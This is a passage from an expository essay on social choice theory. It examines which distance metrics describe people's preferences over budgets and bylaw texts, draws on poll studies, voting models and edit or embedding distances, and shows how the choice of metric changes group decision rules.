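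The concession about dependencies is slightly too broad, because a different distance can express a dependency that all members share. *Multidimensional Spatial Voting with Non-separable Preferences* (2017) argues that voters in mass elections care about how a platform combines its positions, and estimates such combinations from votes with a weighted Euclidean distance. If a proposal differs from a member's ideal by x on one issue and y on another, the squared distance is ax² + by² + 2cxy. When c is positive, differences in the same direction reinforce each other, while differences in opposite directions partly cancel. This suits a freelancer who would accept a higher fee in return for a lower commission. A group whose members agreed on c could use this distance, but the coordinate-wise median would then no longer be strategyproof.

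### How people compare budgets

Most research on budgets assumes one of three measures: the sum of absolute differences (ℓ1), the straight-line distance (ℓ2), or the **Leontief** measure. The Leontief measure divides what each category gets by what the member wants for it and takes the smallest result, so higher is better. *What Are People's Actual Utility Functions in Budget Aggregation?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone's ideal division of 100 units is (50, 30, 20) and each measure favours a different alternative.

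| Budget | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | Leontief |
|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 30, 29) | **18** | 12.73 | 0.82 |
| (43, 40, 17) | 20 | **12.57** | 0.85 |
| (43, 26, 31) | 22 | 13.64 | **0.86** |

Amster and colleagues used online polls to find out which measure people follow. Participants first gave their ideal division of a budget among public services, such as health, education and defence. They then chose between pairs of other budgets. An algorithm built each pair from the participant's ideal so that two measures disagreed about which budget was better. Two questions included the ideal budget as an option, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed to choose it. This removed 31% of participants in polls with three categories and 48% in polls with five, which suggests that comparing whole budgets is hard. The conference version had 623 participants, of whom 461 passed these checks. A later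 revision added polls, and most of its main ones kept 60 to 90 participants after exclusions.

The next table shows how many people followed one measure in at least nine of ten choices when the budget had four categories.

| Comparison | Followed the first | Followed the second | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 against ℓ2 | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| ℓ1 against Leontief | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| ℓ2 against Leontief | 53% | 13% | 34% |

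Straight-line distance does best of the three, but few participants can be judging budgets by it alone, even allowing for occasional mistakes. Someone who did would choose the ℓ2 option over any rival measure's option. Amster and colleagues also tested ℓ2 against the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that heavily penalises cutting a category to almost nothing. Only 2 of 60 people followed ℓ2 in at least nine of ten choices, while 21 followed the divergence.

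Participants were far more consistent about simpler comparisons. In one poll with three categories, the better option moved money from a category the participant thought had too much to one they thought had too little. Of 87 people, 66 chose this option every time and another 13 chose it nine times out of ten. Most people therefore want a budget to move towards their ideal, and their choices differ from the metrics' predictions mainly when a budget moves closer to that ideal in one respect and further away in another.

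The assumption that loss is equal in every direction fitted people's answers poorly. In one poll, researchers asked only people whose ideal gave two categories the same amount which they would rather increase at the other's expense. All three measures imply indifference, but 13 of 31 people favoured the same category in all ten questions, which almost nobody would do by chance. Giving each category its own weight did not solve the problem, since only 12 of 65 people ranked the categories consistently enough to fit such a model. When the model instead had separate weights for increases and decreases, none of 65 people fitted it perfectly, although one mismatch in twelve answers was enough to fail.

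### Does loss grow in proportion to distance?

Comparing gains between members requires knowing the size of each gain as well as the correct ranking. Amster and colleagues report that most people's utility falls in proportion to distance as a budget moves in a straight line away from their ideal. In their test, they moved three extreme budgets the same fraction of the way towards the participant's ideal, and 81% of the comparisons between them kept their original order. However, the order would also stay the same if loss were proportional to squared distance, so the test cannot show that loss is proportional to distance.

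Another poll comes closer to measuring size by asking about two years at once. Suppose someone's ideal budget is (30, 30, 40). They can have their ideal in the first year and (10, 40, 50) in the second, or (20, 40, 40) followed by (20, 30, 50). The second option splits the same total deviation between the years. If people add up each year's straight-line distance from their ideal, they should prefer the first option, because its total is 24.5 and the second's is 28.3. By the triangle inequality, splitting a deviation never reduces the total.

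Only 17 of 88 people met the researchers' criterion for obeying the triangle inequality. Half the participants were consistent in at least three quarters of their answers, and this group chose to split the deviation 73% of the time. Amster and colleagues conclude that distances may be a poor model of what people want. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that loss seems to grow faster than straight-line distance. Squared distance is 600 for the first option and 400 for the second, so it predicts the popular choice even though the underlying distance is a valid metric. The ℓ1 distance is 40 for both, so this example is not evidence against it.

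The result is a problem for the plain gain d(q, s) − d(q, p), which underestimates how much members mind a very distant outcome if loss grows faster than distance. But the result assumes that people add up their utility over two years, and Amster and colleagues call the method preliminary. In an earlier poll, 24 of 39 people always wanted their ideal budget in the first year, so they may not give both years equal weight. When the polls concerned a city's budget instead of a nation's, people chose the two options about equally often. All the participants came from one country, and their payment did not depend on their answers.

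### What a different metric does to the rules

These findings do little to undermine a group's choice to set a single rate by taking the median, which needs only single-peaked preferences. Moving phantoms guarantee that members cannot gain by misreporting their ideal budgets, but only if members judge budgets by ℓ1 distance, which few participants did consistently. Without this guarantee, members would still have to find a misreport that helps them, and nobody did under the normalised median in Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory experiment. The rule that maximises the product of Leontief utilities has even stronger guarantees, but fewer people seem to have the preferences it assumes.

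Under the median-gain rule, the choice of metric can determine who is in the majority. Suppose the cooperative divides its budget using the same five votes, with the equal split again serving as the status quo and a threshold of three, but measures distance by ℓ1.

| Distance | Budget with the highest median gain | Members who gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.239, 0.439, 0.322) | 3, 4 and 5 | 0.067 |
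| ℓ1 | (0.400, 0.400, 0.200) | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.133 |

Under ℓ1, the first and third members are each ⅓ from the status quo and 0.4 from each other, so they cannot both gain more than ½(⅓ + ⅓ − 0.4) ≈ 0.133. They reach this limit at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where the fifth member gains the same amount. Every other group of three includes two members who cannot both gain more than 0.1. Changing the metric therefore raises marketing from 24% of the budget to 40% and makes the fourth member lose instead of gain.

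The total-distance rule is less sensitive in this case. The geometric median also minimises total ℓ1 distance, although many other budgets do too.

Shapiro and Talmon treat the metric as part of the constitution, which the cooperative can amend with a two-thirds majority. The first three members would end up closer to their ideals with the ℓ1 budget, whichever distance they use. Once they know the votes, they have a reason to argue for ℓ1 whether or not it describes their preferences better. A group would do well to choose its metric before anyone knows how it will affect the result.

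A final vote between the winning proposal and the status quo would also help catch cases in which the metric counts opponents as supporters. Members would have no reason to vote dishonestly, because only two options would be left. But the vote could not bring back a good proposal that had been wrongly rejected because of the metric.

### Evidence from elections and legislatures

Political scientists also disagree about whether voters want the closest option. Under **directional voting**, people have a side on each issue and prefer candidates who push harder for that side. If the status quo s is the neutral point, the utility of a proposal p to a member with position q is the inner product ⟨q − s, p − s⟩. In the cooperative, the member at 18% would then prefer cutting the commission from 20% to 10% over cutting it to 18%. Under distance-based utility, that member gains 2 from the cut to 18%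 and loses 6 from the cut to 10%.

The two theories are closely related, because the gain in squared distance is

2⟨q − s, p − s⟩ − ‖p − s‖².

The first term is twice the directional utility and the second is a penalty for the size of the change. For small changes the penalty hardly matters, so both theories predict nearly the same votes. They differ most clearly on proposals that go well past a voter's ideal. Suzuki and Vetta describe a vigorous philosophical, theoretical and experimental debate about the two theories and mixtures of them. In their own model they keep the standard assumption of closeness. If group members vote by direction, the median of their reported positions may be a much smaller change than the majority wants.

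Records of legislators' votes seem to offer better evidence for distance, since models that assume it often predict those votes well. These models work backwards by searching for the positions that make the recorded votes most likely. In the distance-based model that Lee and colleagues published in December 2025, legislators and bills all have positions in the same space. If legislator i is at zᵢ and bill j is at wⱼ, the probability P of a vote in favour satisfies

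g(P) = μ − γ‖zᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where g turns a probability into a score without upper or lower limits. The further a bill is from a legislator, the less likely the legislator is to support it.

A good fit shows that legislators and bills can be arranged so that distance predicts votes. The test is harder for a group that uses distance to make decisions, because its metric fixes the positions of budgets and texts before anyone votes. The model also has no position for the status quo, so it cannot show whether legislators compare a bill's distance with the existing law's.

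The spatial model becomes easier to refute when the candidates' positions are known and the same people vote in several elections. Suppose all candidates are on a line from left to right, and the halfway point between the two candidates is at 40 in one election and 60 in another. Under the model, someone who votes for the left-hand candidate in the first election and the right-hand candidate in the second would need an ideal point both below 40 and above 60, which is impossible. Henry and Mourifié, in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, developed a formal test of this kind and strongly rejected the spatial model in all three US national elections they examined.

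They also considered a model in which voters value a candidate's quality regardless of policy. Quality may explain part of the failure, since people can vote for a more distant candidate whom they consider more competent. Budgets and bylaws have no personal qualities, so the rejection is weaker evidence against using distance for them.

### How many dimensions do preferences need?

A spatial model can also fail because it has too few dimensions. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, notes that straight-line distance can reproduce any set of rankings if the space has enough dimensions. A budget example shows why m − 1 dimensions are enough for m options. Suppose each option is a budget that spends everything on one category. The squared distance from a member's ideal budget q to the option for category a is ‖q‖² + 1 − 2qₐ, so the member prefers options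 whose categories get larger shares of q. We can produce any ranking by choosing those shares.

Anna Bogomolnaia and Jean-François Laslier found nearly exact limits on the number of dimensions needed to represent rankings by distance. With n voters and m options, the smaller of n and m − 1 is always enough, as Bulteau and Chen (2022) report in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*. Some sets of rankings need at least the smaller of n − 1 and m − 1. For 100 voters and 20 options, both limits are 19. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (2022) cites a similar result for ℓ1.

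The cycles described earlier are among the hardest preferences to represent by distance. If five members rank five options in the same circular order, each starting one place further round, three dimensions are too few to position the members and options so that every member prefers nearer options to farther ones.

In *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022), Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre studied how common such failures are by calculating a lower limit on the probability that random rankings contain one of these cycles. When the number of dimensions is much smaller than the numbers of voters and options, almost no random set of rankings fits. Real rankings are less varied than random ones, but *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) cites experiments in which many real elections did not fit into two dimensions either.

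In all these results, the researcher can place the options after seeing the rankings. If any metric is also allowed, distances can fit almost any rankings, so the claim that people prefer closer outcomes has little content until someone specifies the metric. Any distances between 1 and 2 satisfy the triangle inequality. If the ideal points are separate from the options, we can put each voter's first choice at a distance just above 1 from their ideal point, the second choice slightly farther away, and so on.

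When the members' ideal points are themselves the options, even this freedom may not be enough. Suppose three members each submit a draft of the bylaws, A, B and C:

- The member who wants A prefers B to C, so A must be closer to B than to C.
- The member who wants B prefers C to A, so B must be closer to C than to A.
- The member who wants C prefers A to B, so C must be closer to A than to B.

A metric d would have to satisfy d(A, B) < d(A, C) < d(B, C) < d(A, B), which is impossible.

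Eguia (2011), in *Foundations of spatial preferences*, studies preferences over objects with several attributes. He gives necessary and sufficient conditions on one person's preferences for the objects to be mapped so that a particular formula, such as ℓ1 or squared ℓ2 distance, gives that person's utility. For several people, he characterises the preferences that fit a weighted ℓ1 distance. A group would have to check such conditions before it could justify its metric by its members' preferences. For example, an amount in euros may not be the right scale if members care about percentage changes.

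Another option is to rely less on the metric. Nehring and Puppe, in *Multi-Dimensional Social Choice under Frugal Information*, assume the group knows only its members' ideal points and some general properties of their preferences. For budgets, they propose the **Tukey median**, which doesn't require measuring anyone's gain. It is a point chosen to maximise the smallest number of ideal points in any half-space containing it.

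### Edit distance and the word "not"

Legal texts show most clearly how a metric can go wrong. Edit distance counts insertions and deletions regardless of how they affect the meaning. If the units are words, changing "Members may vote by proxy" to "Members may not vote by proxy" reverses the rule but takes only one edit. Changing it to "Members are permitted to vote by proxy" keeps the meaning but takes four edits, one deletion and three insertions.

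This can make a member appear to support the opposite of what they want. Suppose the bylaws are blank and a member's ideal text is "Members are permitted to vote by proxy". The blank page is seven edits from this ideal. The proposal "Members may not vote by proxy" is only five edits away, because the two sentences share four words. The member's calculated gain is 7 − 5 = 2, so the group would count them in favour of the ban.

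Shapiro and Talmon recognise that substituting a synonym can produce a large edit distance and adding a negation can produce a small one. They describe the metric of Bulteau and colleagues as counting edits to characters, but it counts edits to whole sentences. The ban and the permission are then different sentences, two edits apart, and a blank page is one edit from either. The member's gain from the ban is −1, as it should be. But their gain from "Members may vote by proxy", which means the same as their own text, is also −1. Counting sentences therefore removes the false support for the ban, but it also makes the member appear to oppose a harmless rewording.

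A semantic distance would have to place the two permissions close together and the ban far from both. Two texts with the same meaning should be at distance zero, so the group would have to treat them as one point to satisfy the definition of a metric. The distance must also depend on the whole document, since changing a definition in one clause can reverse the effect of another.

One candidate is the angle between two texts' **embeddings**, the lists of numbers that Briman and colleagues used in their simulations. But texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings, so a rule and its negation may be close together. Embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, but one minus the cosine is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which the angle obeys. For two embeddings at right angles, one minus the cosine is 1, but the distances from each to a third embedding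 halfway between them add up to only 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58.

Shapiro and Talmon say that a group can use any distance between texts without losing any of their general guarantees, but this holds for only some of the guarantees. The guarantee that proposals cannot cycle within a decision holds for any distance, because it requires only that each proposal has a fixed score. The limit on the compromise gap depends on the triangle inequality. One minus the cosine violates this inequality, so two proposals 0.29 apart can differ by 0.71 in what they are worth to a member. The proof that every epoch ends also uses the inequality, to show that only a limited number of proposals can stay a minimum distance apart. The proof that the total-distance rule follows a majority whose members share an ideal point uses it too.

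Even a semantic distance that satisfies the triangle inequality may not match what members want. Thorburn and colleagues warn that embeddings can closely approximate arbitrary preferences only if the number of dimensions is a substantial fraction of the number of people or options. A group could test a proposed distance as Amster and colleagues tested theirs, by showing members pairs of drafts and checking whether each member picks the draft that is closer to their own by that distance.
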